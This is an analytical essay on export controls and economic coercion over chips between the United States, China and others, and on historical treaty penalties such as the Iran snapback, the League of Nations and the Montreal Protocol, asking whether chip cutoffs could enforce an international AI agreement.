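Huawei makes phones and network equipment and designs its own chips. In January 2019 American prosecutors charged it with bank fraud and sanctions violations over its business in Iran. On 16 May the Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List, citing the Iran charges but naming no terms for lifting the restriction. A week later Trump said Huawei might be included in a trade deal with China, and after meeting Xi in June he said American firms could sell to it again. The department granted some licences, but Huawei stayed on the list, and the two governments' January 2020 trade agreement did not cover it.

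Meanwhile TSMC was still making Huawei's best chips in Taiwan. In May 2020 the Commerce Department claimed authority over chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American tools or software, and in August it extended the rule to almost any chip Huawei might buy. TSMC had 120 days to finish existing orders. Washington had made no demands of Huawei, so the delay only gave the company time to stockpile. Huawei had already increased its inventories by about 73 percent in 2019.

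Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, and its revenue fell 29 percent in 2021. By 2024 revenue was almost back to its 2020 level, and Huawei was selling phones with advanced chips made by SMIC. The restrictions did more to limit Huawei's access to chips. They ended its direct access to TSMC's factories, although it obtained some TSMC chips through another company.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

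The October 2022 controls extended this approach from one company to the whole of China. Three weeks before they came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. China could satisfy that aim only by staying behind. Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that officials expected the United States to gain power over China if it had the leading AI companies and the most data centres.

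The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were slower only at exchanging data. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange limit and tightened the performance test, which brought both chips under the rules. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. Beijing asked for relief throughout. When Chinese officials raised the controls with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in August 2023, she told them that the United States did not negotiate over national security.

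China responded with its own export restrictions. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened the chip controls again, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The ban did not lead Washington to relax the controls, but it showed that Beijing was willing to use its control over raw materials.

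### Japan and South Korea

Japan came closer to using chip supplies for coercion. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Nippon Steel to compensate Koreans who had been forced to work for it under Japanese colonial rule. The Japanese government argued that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims, and ministers talked of retaliation if Korean courts seized Japanese companies' assets. In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials used to make chips and displays: photoresists, fluorinated polyimides and hydrogen fluoride. South Korea bought more than 90 percent of its photoresists and fluorinated polyimides from Japan, and about 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride.

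Japan denied that the restrictions were retaliation for the court ruling and blamed weak Korean export controls. It therefore never told Seoul what to do about the ruling to have them lifted. Japan approved some licences from August, and Korean chip factories kept running while their owners found other suppliers. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020. Seoul complained to the World Trade Organization and announced that it would leave a military intelligence pact with Japan, but suspended the withdrawal hours before it took effect.

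In March 2023 South Korea's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced that a Korean foundation would pay the compensation, and Japan lifted the controls that month. Tokyo got much of what it apparently wanted. But by then the controls were hurting South Korea very little, and Yoon had campaigned on better relations with Japan, so his election explains the concession better than the controls do. Krustev and Morgan would expect much the same in a dispute that had lasted almost four years.

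### Rare earths for chip software

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Five days later the Commerce Department halted Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China without making a demand.

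China was slow to issue licences. Its exports of rare earth magnets in May were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run short of them. On 12 May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs that had risen above 100 percent. Washington believed that Beijing had also promised to release the minerals. Beijing was angry about a new American warning that companies anywhere could break US law by using Huawei's AI chips, and each side accused the other of violating the deal.

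The United States then restricted goods that China would find hard to replace. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, said the Commerce Department sent it a letter on 29 May restricting its exports to China (Synopsys, 2025). Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together had more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for such software, according to Chinese state media cited in Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025). Washington also restricted exports of ethane, which China uses to make plastic, and suspended licences to ship jet engines for a Chinese airliner.

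This time there was a condition that China could meet. After talks in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had imposed the restrictions "when those rare earths were not coming" (Holton, Smout and colleagues, 2025, *US, China reach framework deal to ease export restrictions*). He later said that China would deliver rare earths and then "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025, *Lutnick says U.S.-China trade truce signed, 10 deals imminent*).

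The two sides eased their restrictions on each other in stages. In late June the Commerce Department let energy companies load ethane onto tankers and ship it to China, but not unload it there without further permission. American manufacturers were then still waiting for Chinese approvals. On 2 July the department withdrew the software restrictions, as Synopsys (2025) announced. They had lasted 34 days. Beijing had agreed to review export applications, but it kept its licensing system, so it could slow the supply again.

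Less than two weeks later, Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* dates the ban to April and its reversal to three months later. Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then described the H20 as part of the same bargain. Washington had not presented it that way in April, five days after China introduced its rare earth controls. The reversal also gave China less than it seemed to, because Beijing soon discouraged its companies from buying the chip.

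### The October threats

The truce broke down again in the autumn. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a business on the Entity List. Ten days later China expanded its rare earth controls to cover more metals and, from 1 December, to require licences for some foreign-made products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. China would review applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. Beijing had in effect adopted the American method of claiming authority over goods made abroad, and a strict reading of the rules could have delayed chip production in Taiwan and South Korea.

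On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software", both from 1 November. He met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and drop its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year, remove 10 percentage points of tariffs and suspend new measures against Chinese shipping. The Wiley law firm's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* describes the suspension of the Affiliates Rule as an exchange for China's delay of its October controls.

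The strictest Chinese rules and Trump's new tariff were still threats when the two leaders met. Each side could see what the other was about to do and expected heavy losses, and they settled before the deadlines. The bargaining models predict that threats will work this way, although here each government was both sender and target.

China was also withholding finished chips that month. On 30 September the Dutch government issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, because it feared the owner would move production and know-how to China. Four days later China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages simple chips that carmakers use by the hundred. Honda had to halt a plant in Mexico. China told the Dutch government to withdraw its order. Exports began to resume after Busan, and the Dutch suspended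 the order on 19 November. But a Dutch court had separately removed Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, and that decision stayed in force, so China got only part of what it wanted.

### H200s and rented chips

The White House list from Busan had not mentioned the H200, which is more powerful than the H20. When Trump allowed its sale to China in December 2025, he named no Chinese concession in return. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express reports that a seller could export to China no more than half of what it shipped to American customers, that laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and that Washington charged a 25 percent tariff on them. These conditions applied to the companies and required nothing of the Chinese government.

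Beijing's import limits then kept most of the approved chips out of mainland China, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them by November 2026. Washington never approved sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Chinese companies could still rent the newest chips in foreign data centres. Miller cites estimates that these rentals supplied a fifth of the AI computing power that Chinese technology companies used, and could supply a third in 2027. He notes that some analysts saw this dependence as a source of leverage, but Washington restricted the rentals in November 2026 without making a demand.

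The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the new rule, which requires exporters to get a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is roughly the performance of 760 H200s. The Commerce Department counts linked data centres together so that operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a project between sites. Most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence.

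The rule does contain a conditional threat, aimed at third countries. The department said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerated evasion, or lower their export status. A government can avoid those penalties by policing its own data centres. It is too early to say whether the threat has worked.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. Beijing also called the move "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, but it could do nothing to have the rule withdrawn.

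China held back from its most damaging response. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban, but only for two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, noted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the new date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce, and that a separate ban on supplying the American military remains in force. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests that China held back because it sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls and expects that reimposing the rare earth restrictions would destroy the truce. However, on 30 November China imposed new worldwide export controls on advanced robots and their parts.

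### The record so far

The table counts a demand as "unstated" when the sender had an obvious grievance but did not say what would end the restriction.

| Episode | Demand the target could meet | Threatened first | Imposed | What the target did | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US against Huawei, 2019–20 | None | Not in 2019; 120 days' notice in 2020 | Yes | Stockpiled, then turned to SMIC | No, but some licences |
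| Japan against South Korea, 2019 | Unstated | Only in general terms | Yes, as licensing | Changed suppliers; a new government settled in 2023 | Yes, March 2023 |
| US controls on China, 2022 and 2023 | None | No | Yes | Stockpiled, built its own chips, restricted minerals | Partly, from December 2025 |
| China's rare earth licences, April 2025 | Unstated | No | Yes | Cut tariffs, then restricted software | Partly |
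| US ban on the H20, April 2025 | None at the time | No | Yes | Agreed to speed up rare earths in a wider deal | Yes, July 2025 |
| US curbs on chip software, May 2025 | Resume rare earth exports | No | Yes | Promised to process licences, partly delivered | Yes, after 34 days |
| China against Nexperia, October 2025 | Withdraw the Dutch order | No | Yes | Suspended the order | Yes, November 2025 |
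| China's wider rare earth controls, October 2025 | Unstated | Yes, with start dates | Mostly not | Suspended the Affiliates Rule | Suspended |
| Trump's tariff and software threat, October 2025 | Drop the October controls | Yes, three weeks ahead | No | Suspended the controls | Threat withdrawn |
| US licences for the H200, 2025–26 | None | Not applicable | No, a relaxation | Limited imports | Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |
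| US rule on rented chips, November 2026 | None | No | Yes | Threatened countermeasures | Not by early December 2026 |

The United States set out to deny chips to Huawei and to China, and asked for nothing in return. Their lack of concessions therefore doesn't show whether a conditional threat would work. The H20 ban is harder to classify, because Washington set terms for allowing sales only after imposing it.

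In all three episodes with a stated demand, the sender got at least part of what it demanded within two months. That is high compared with the rates in TIES, but three cases are too few to establish a success rate. They were also easy cases, because each sender asked the target to undo a measure less than two months old. China did not have to give up a long-standing policy to release rare earths, and the Dutch government could restore the position of a few weeks earlier. The list also leaves out threats that governments made in private and then dropped.

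Most of the bargaining took place when each side could cut the other off. China had little success getting the 2022 controls lifted until it restricted something American factories needed immediately. The United States made little progress on rare earths until it restricted software, ethane and engines. Each government could then offer to end the other's losses by lifting its own restriction, which made a deal easy to describe and check.

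### Lost credibility or a successful exchange?

Critics of the reversals think they taught China that the United States would retreat. The United States had justified its export controls on national security grounds, then traded some of them for minerals. Before the terms were clear, Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, told Fortune (2025) that negotiating over export controls would be unprecedented for the United States. The benefits also look small. An unnamed source familiar with the American discussions told Reuters, in a report carried by Oman Observer, that the deal meant "going back to a status quo" of February or March. The Straits Times credits China's own controls with helping make Washington back down.

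On this view, the reversal in July encouraged Beijing to go further in October. Peterson's finding that targets resist more after the United States has backed down is consistent with this. China now treats new American controls as breaches of a bargain. When Washington restricted rented chips, China's commerce ministry complained in Global Times that this departed from a consensus between the two presidents.

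Defenders can reply that Lutnick publicly stated his condition for lifting the software curbs, and that the government lifted them after China agreed to process export licences. The unnamed source told Reuters that the United States had "escalated to de-escalate", adding many restrictions so that China would back off on rare earths. Washington also continued to deny China its best chips, and the rule on rented chips shows that it was still willing to tighten controls a year after the truce.

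The software curbs would probably count, narrowly, as a success under HSE's scoring, since China granted part of the demand and the curbs seem to have contributed substantially to that result. TIES coders might record a negotiated settlement instead. Pape's standard is harder to apply, because Washington imposed the software, ethane and engine restrictions together and nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

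The verdict also depends on which event counts as the start of the dispute. If it began in May 2025, when China was holding back rare earths, the United States used a cutoff to get most of what it wanted. If it began with Trump's tariffs, the United States started the dispute, lost access to minerals it had been buying freely, and made concessions on export controls to get some of them back, though it kept part of the tariffs. The White House had described the Busan deal as the de facto removal of the controls China had imposed since 2023, but a year later rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war, according to a Reuters analysis republished by AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

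The exchange reading fits the software curbs better, since the condition, the concession and the relief came in that order. The H20 ban fits the critics' reading, because Washington named no condition when it banned the chip, so Beijing had reason to conclude that it could get American controls lifted by inflicting enough pain. The events of October 2025 don't settle which reading is right, because China's escalation followed both the July reversal and the new Affiliates Rule, and either could have caused it.

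The next evidence should come soon, as the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and China's suspension of its minerals ban ends on 27 January. The United States plans a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods and has warned that it could double the rate if talks collapse, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. If Washington relaxes the rule on rented chips to keep minerals flowing, it will again have traded away a control it introduced without conditions.

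## Have cutoffs enforced international agreements before?

Most chip restrictions since 2018 grew out of one government's grievance at the time. When an international agreement includes a penalty clause, by contrast, the parties define the offence and the punishment before any violation occurs, and the state they punish has usually accepted both. They demand only that it keep its promise, which other governments can support without taking sides in a quarrel. Mertens found that targets rarely retaliate when an international organization backs the sanctions, which suggests that this support is valuable.

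Governments have backed agreements on nuclear weapons, military aggression, the ozone layer and wildlife with threats of economic cutoffs. These cases differ in who could impose the cutoff and how much choice that party had.

### Counting violations that never happen

The sanctions datasets say little about such penalties, because Morgan and colleagues open no TIES case for a state that obeys a standing law.

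Suppose 100 states join a treaty, and ten of them would break it if there were no penalty. The penalty deters eight. The other two break the treaty and hold out under sanctions. TIES would record two cases, both failures, although the penalty prevented eight of the ten violations. A coder who counted every compliant member as a success would credit the penalty with 98 successes instead of eight. The correct figure depends on how many states would have cheated without the penalty, which nobody can observe.

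Researchers can estimate a penalty's effect only indirectly, by comparing states that would lose a lot from it with states that would lose little. They then check whether the two groups' behavior differed only after the penalty existed. One political scientist has done this for nuclear weapons.

### American law and the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them, but it sets no penalty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the US Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 cutting off American aid to countries that conducted a nuclear test or traded bomb-fuel technology without adequate safeguards.

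Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that US nonproliferation laws deterred states that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The states that start them anyway have little to lose, so sanctions on them usually fail.

Using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that states dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the threat of US sanctions became credible in the late 1970s. He measured dependence by a state's trade with the United States, the American aid it received and the American troops it hosted. In the raw counts given in Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

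Miller also compiled a list of American sanctions against proliferators. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), which discusses his later book *Stopping the Bomb*, reports that sanctions stopped programmes already under way in only three of 22 cases. The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

South Korea and Taiwan gave way. Miller argues this was because both had started their programmes before Congress passed its laws and had not expected sanctions. Hovi and colleagues think imposed sanctions can work only if the target has made this kind of mistake. But Taiwan is a doubtful success, and Pape removed it from his list. Its programme ended only in 1988, when one of its senior scientists defected and Washington insisted that it shut down a reactor.

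The reviewers in the roundtable broadly accept Miller's argument but question how much of the change he can attribute to sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the NPT came into force only a few years before the American laws, so comparing the years before and after 1976 may also capture the treaty's effect. Julia Macdonald raises the same problem with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that began restricting sales of nuclear technology in the mid-1970s.

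Miller replies that four states, Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa, started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. He adds that supply restrictions should have held back everyone, since the Soviet Union also belonged to the suppliers' club, yet only countries firmly aligned with the United States stopped starting programmes. This is a good answer on supply, but it deals less well with the possibility that American allies had less need of a bomb because American forces protected them. They had that protection before 1976 too, so it cannot explain the whole change, but there are too few programmes to separate the two effects cleanly.

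Macdonald's other criticism, that Miller mostly infers a threat's credibility from the target's compliance, is harder to answer. Miller concedes that he has little evidence of what these governments said in private. She suggests that Taiwan may have believed the American threats all along and continued because it feared that Washington would abandon it anyway, or because it thought it could hide the work.

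Jayita Sarkar lists exceptions to the US rules, including President Carter's waivers that let nuclear fuel go to India and Washington's tolerance of Pakistan's programme while the United States needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but argues that it was much stricter than before 1964.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which triggered US sanctions laws. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American research institute, a president who has reliable evidence of a violation must make a formal finding and cannot decline to apply these laws. President Clinton imposed the sanctions, but within about two months Congress exempted farm credits because American wheat growers stood to lose sales to Pakistan. In 1999 Congress gave the president indefinite authority to waive the sanctions on both countries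 (Arms Control Association, *Confrontation and Retreat*, 2000). President Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban.

The law made the initial penalty automatic, but politicians could still change it later. It also gave India and Pakistan no sensible way to get relief, since neither could undo a test. The sanctions could have ended in compliance only if both countries had disarmed, and both had already accepted the penalty for refusing.

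### How Iran's snapback worked

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to take this kind of discretion away from governments that might become reluctant to enforce it. Iran limited its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. China and Russia could veto any new sanctions, so the United States and its European allies wanted a way to restore the old ones without a vote they might lose.

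A permanent member of the UN Security Council can normally veto sanctions to protect a friendly country. The Iran nuclear deal kept members from blocking the return of the old sanctions this way by changing the question the Council would vote on. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

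However, the clause took effect only if a state sent the notification, and for six years no state with an undisputed right to send it did. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, although international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members said a state that had left the deal could not use the clause, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*.

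Britain, France and Germany held off on using the snapback much longer. It would restore every UN sanction at once and probably end the deal, so it was a poor response to any single breach. The clause offered no smaller penalty, such as the money ZTE had to place in escrow under its 2018 settlement. Iran had also threatened to leave the NPT.

The three governments did not trigger the snapback until 28 August 2025. By then Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. The right to use the snapback would expire in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. The deadline made the threat more believable, since the Europeans would lose their leverage if they waited, but it left little time to negotiate.

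The Europeans offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its enriched uranium. They said Iran did not engage seriously with the offer, but Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said his proposals had shown good faith. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, described in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). On 27 September six old resolutions came back into force, restoring sanctions that included an arms embargo.

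The clause's procedure worked as its designers intended, but the threat failed. Iran refused the terms during the 30 days and responded to the sanctions by suspending a new agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. The sanctions thus reduced what other governments could learn about the violation.

Iran also disputed the penalty's legality, arguing that the Europeans had in effect abandoned the deal themselves and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes, as IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* reports. Britain replied in the Council that the resolution required only a notification, according to the United Nations record. Russia and China refused to recognize the result. The snapback clause kept them from vetoing the sanctions but could not make them enforce those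 sanctions. China's refusal mattered more than the vote because China was buying most of Iran's oil.

The UN sanctions that returned under the snapback also added little to the economic harm Iran faced. American sanctions had already driven off most Western companies, and Iran had long experience of adapting to them. The UN measures covered weapons, missiles, nuclear goods and named individuals, but did not ban oil sales. Iran had seen in 2018 that compliance did not protect it from American sanctions.

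Miller (2019) urges governments to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful when a state keeps its side of a bargain, for example by offering export credits to companies that are nervous about returning. This matters for deterrence as well as bargaining, because the threat of sanctions gives a state no reason to obey a rule if it expects the penalty either way.

### The oil the League did not withhold

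The League of Nations had a stricter penalty on paper. Article 16 of its Covenant required members, without a vote, to immediately cut off all trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. In 1921, however, the members agreed that each would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, and that they could apply the measures gradually.

The threat of Article 16 worked on small states. In November 1921, Britain asked the League's Council to consider sanctions against Yugoslavia, whose troops had entered Albania, and Yugoslavia withdrew. Greece pulled out of Bulgaria in 1925 after the League intervened. Both countries were weak, and the great powers agreed on what each should do.

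Italy, a great power, invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Within a few days the League of Nations Council found it in breach of the League's Covenant, and 50 of the 54 members agreed. From 18 November they refused to sell Italy arms, lend it money or buy its goods, and they withheld rubber, tin and several other metals. They did not withhold coal, steel or oil, even though Italy produced almost no oil and its army in Ethiopia depended on trucks and aircraft.

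League members discussed an oil embargo for months. Mussolini signaled that he would treat one as an act of war. Britain and France did not want to fight him, and they hoped to keep him as an ally against Germany. They also pointed to the United States, which was outside the League and could have sold Italy more oil. In February 1936 a committee of experts reported that an embargo would take effect in three to three and a half months if American exports stayed at their normal level. An embargo that began with the other sanctions in November would therefore have taken effect by early March. One that began after the report would have been too late, because Italian troops took Addis Ababa on 5 May. The League lifted its sanctions in July.

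Hitler's interpreter later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. Mussolini had reason to flatter himself and mock the League, and a week is implausible given the experts' estimate. But League members never found out whether an embargo would have worked, because they chose sanctions based on what they could tolerate imposing.

In an AI agreement, chips would be the equivalent of oil in Italy's case. Governments could respond to a violation with tariffs or travel bans and still call it enforcement. That case suggests that the target would use threats to deter a chip cutoff, the one measure that mattered, and that a rule requiring members to act would not make them choose a cutoff.

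### Trade bans that protected the ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the most successful precedent. It required its parties to cut their production and use of CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer, and to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. The parties banned CFC imports from those countries in 1990, exports to them in 1993, and then imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same limits.

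The Montreal Protocol's trade bans applied to countries that refused to join, which anyone could check, and the treaty set the dates. Governments only had to enforce the bans at their own borders. The bans cost them little and in some ways helped them, because they kept CFC factories from moving to countries without limits and undercutting firms that had switched to substitutes. Since governments had their own reasons to impose the cutoff, they did not have to prove their resolve.

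Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. The economist Scott Barrett, among others, gives its trade bans much of the credit. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, joined in 1992, probably to protect those markets. But China and India had held out for help with the cost of switching to substitutes, and they joined in 1991 and 1992, after the parties agreed to set up a fund for developing countries. The bans and the fund arrived at almost the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each achieved.

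The parties to the Montreal Protocol treated members that broke the rules more gently than countries that had not joined. In 1995 Russia told them that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. They allowed it to export CFCs only to a few former Soviet neighbours, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. This combination worked, though late, on a large state that was short of money rather than determined to cheat.

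Violations were also hard to hide for long. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019, without any trade penalty. The evidence came from air samples, which no government could keep from the others, and nothing comparable would reveal a large AI training run.

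Above all, CFCs were easy to give up. Companies found substitutes for most uses within a few years, and no government thought its security depended on CFCs.

### Suspending the trade in wildlife

Under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, a country that exports orchids, reptile skins or live parrots certifies in a permit that the trade is legal and will not harm the species. When a country fails to pass the necessary laws, file its reports or control smuggling, the convention's Standing Committee can recommend that other members stop trading listed species with it. The committee acts for the whole membership between conferences, and no member has a veto. Its recommendations are not strictly binding, but members generally follow them.

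The committee normally sends warnings and sets a deadline, so most of its cases have a threat stage. Five well-known confrontations show how these cases can end.

| Target | Complaint | Was the threat enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand, 1991 | Weak wildlife law | No. It passed a new law, and the suspension ended after about a year |
| Italy, 1992 | Poor enforcement | No. It tightened its rules, and the suspension ended within a year |
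| China, 1993 | Trade in rhino horn and tiger bone | Yes. It banned the trade while the United States was also threatening sanctions |
| Thailand, 2014 | Open ivory market | Yes. It passed an ivory law before the deadline |
| Mexico, 2023 | Illegal fishing that endangers a rare porpoise | No. It revised its plan, and the suspension ended in about two weeks |

The threat alone was enough in two of the five cases, and a short suspension was enough in the other three. These cases are not a representative sample, because writers on the convention tend to pick cases with a clear ending. Some countries, including Somalia and Djibouti, have spent well over a decade under suspension, mostly because their governments had little capacity to pass and enforce laws. Calculating a proper success rate would require counting every warning in the committee's minutes. The convention's public list names only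 the countries currently under suspension, so it leaves out those that complied after a warning, the same bias that made HSE misleading about threats.

China's ban came closest to a concession by a great power, but the trade China gave up was small and already drawing international criticism. The committee also asked Thailand to pass a law, which it could do in months, and the orchid growers who would have suffered from a suspension had a strong reason to want it passed.

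### What the successful penalties had in common

| Penalty | Trigger | Who decides | How automatic | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear laws | Unsafeguarded trade in bomb-fuel technology, or a test | The president, under laws Congress can change | Mandatory, but with waivers | Dependent states rarely started programmes; sanctions stopped ongoing ones in 3 of 22 cases |
| Iran snapback | "Significant non-performance" | Any one participant | Automatic 30 days after notification | Sanctions returned in 2025 without a concession |
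| League of Nations, Article 16 | War in breach of the Covenant | Each member for itself | Automatic only on paper | Threats worked on small states; sanctions failed against Italy |
| Montreal Protocol | Staying outside the treaty | The treaty itself | Fixed dates | Every UN member joined |
| CITES | Weak laws, missing reports or smuggling | Standing Committee | Case by case, after warnings | Many quick concessions, some suspensions lasting years |

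Automatic penalties did not consistently work better than discretionary ones. The snapback was hard to block but failed, while CITES suspensions depend on a committee's judgment and often work. Most targets that complied depended on the senders for something they valued and had to give up little. South Korea gave up more, because it abandoned a weapons option while facing a hostile neighbour, but it relied on the United States for its defence and could not easily replace that protection.

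Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that civil nuclear programmes make a state no more likely to seek the bomb, partly because they attract inspectors and give the state more to lose from sanctions. A commercial AI industry that ran on foreign chips would also give a state more to lose by violating an agreement. But it would give the state more of the means to do so, because a data centre that serves ordinary customers can also train a prohibited model, whereas getting from a power reactor to a bomb takes further steps that inspectors can look for.

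The penalties also worked best when the enforcers agreed with each other and were not the likely violators. Andrew Coe argues in the roundtable that Washington and Moscow cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons because each feared that the other would arm its friends. The NPT let both keep their arsenals. Under an agreement that capped AI development in the United States and China, the strongest parties would have to accept the penalty themselves, as the League's members asked Italy to do. Smaller states that depend on foreign chips would be closer to South Korea's position, and a penalty clause would probably restrain them more reliably.

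## Could a threat to withhold chips hold a state to an AI agreement?

No binding international agreement limits how far a country may develop AI, so a penalty clause would have to come with a new treaty. The United States and China, whose consent such a treaty would need most, have only started to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. About a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Reuters, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). Neither measure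 limits what either country may build.

The main result on AI from Shenzhen was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent announced it on television, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors might well expect a cap on computing power to destroy that much value.

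Wider talks have not gone further. The United States planned to press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the group to adopt an AI "pact" when he hosts its summit in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek article based on reporting by Politico. He would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what the pact would contain. In Geneva, 128 states agreed in November 2026 to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but they left open whether it would be binding, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Those talks require consensus, so any state can block a rule.

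### Proposals that rely on the chip supply

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own developers of the most advanced AI, share the benefits with poorer members, and keep outsiders from getting chips and large amounts of cloud computing. International experts and fellow members would check each state's compliance. Noncompliant states "would risk being expelled" and "thus cut off from frontier AI hardware and software". O'Keefe does not explain who would decide on an expulsion or how an expelled state could regain membership.

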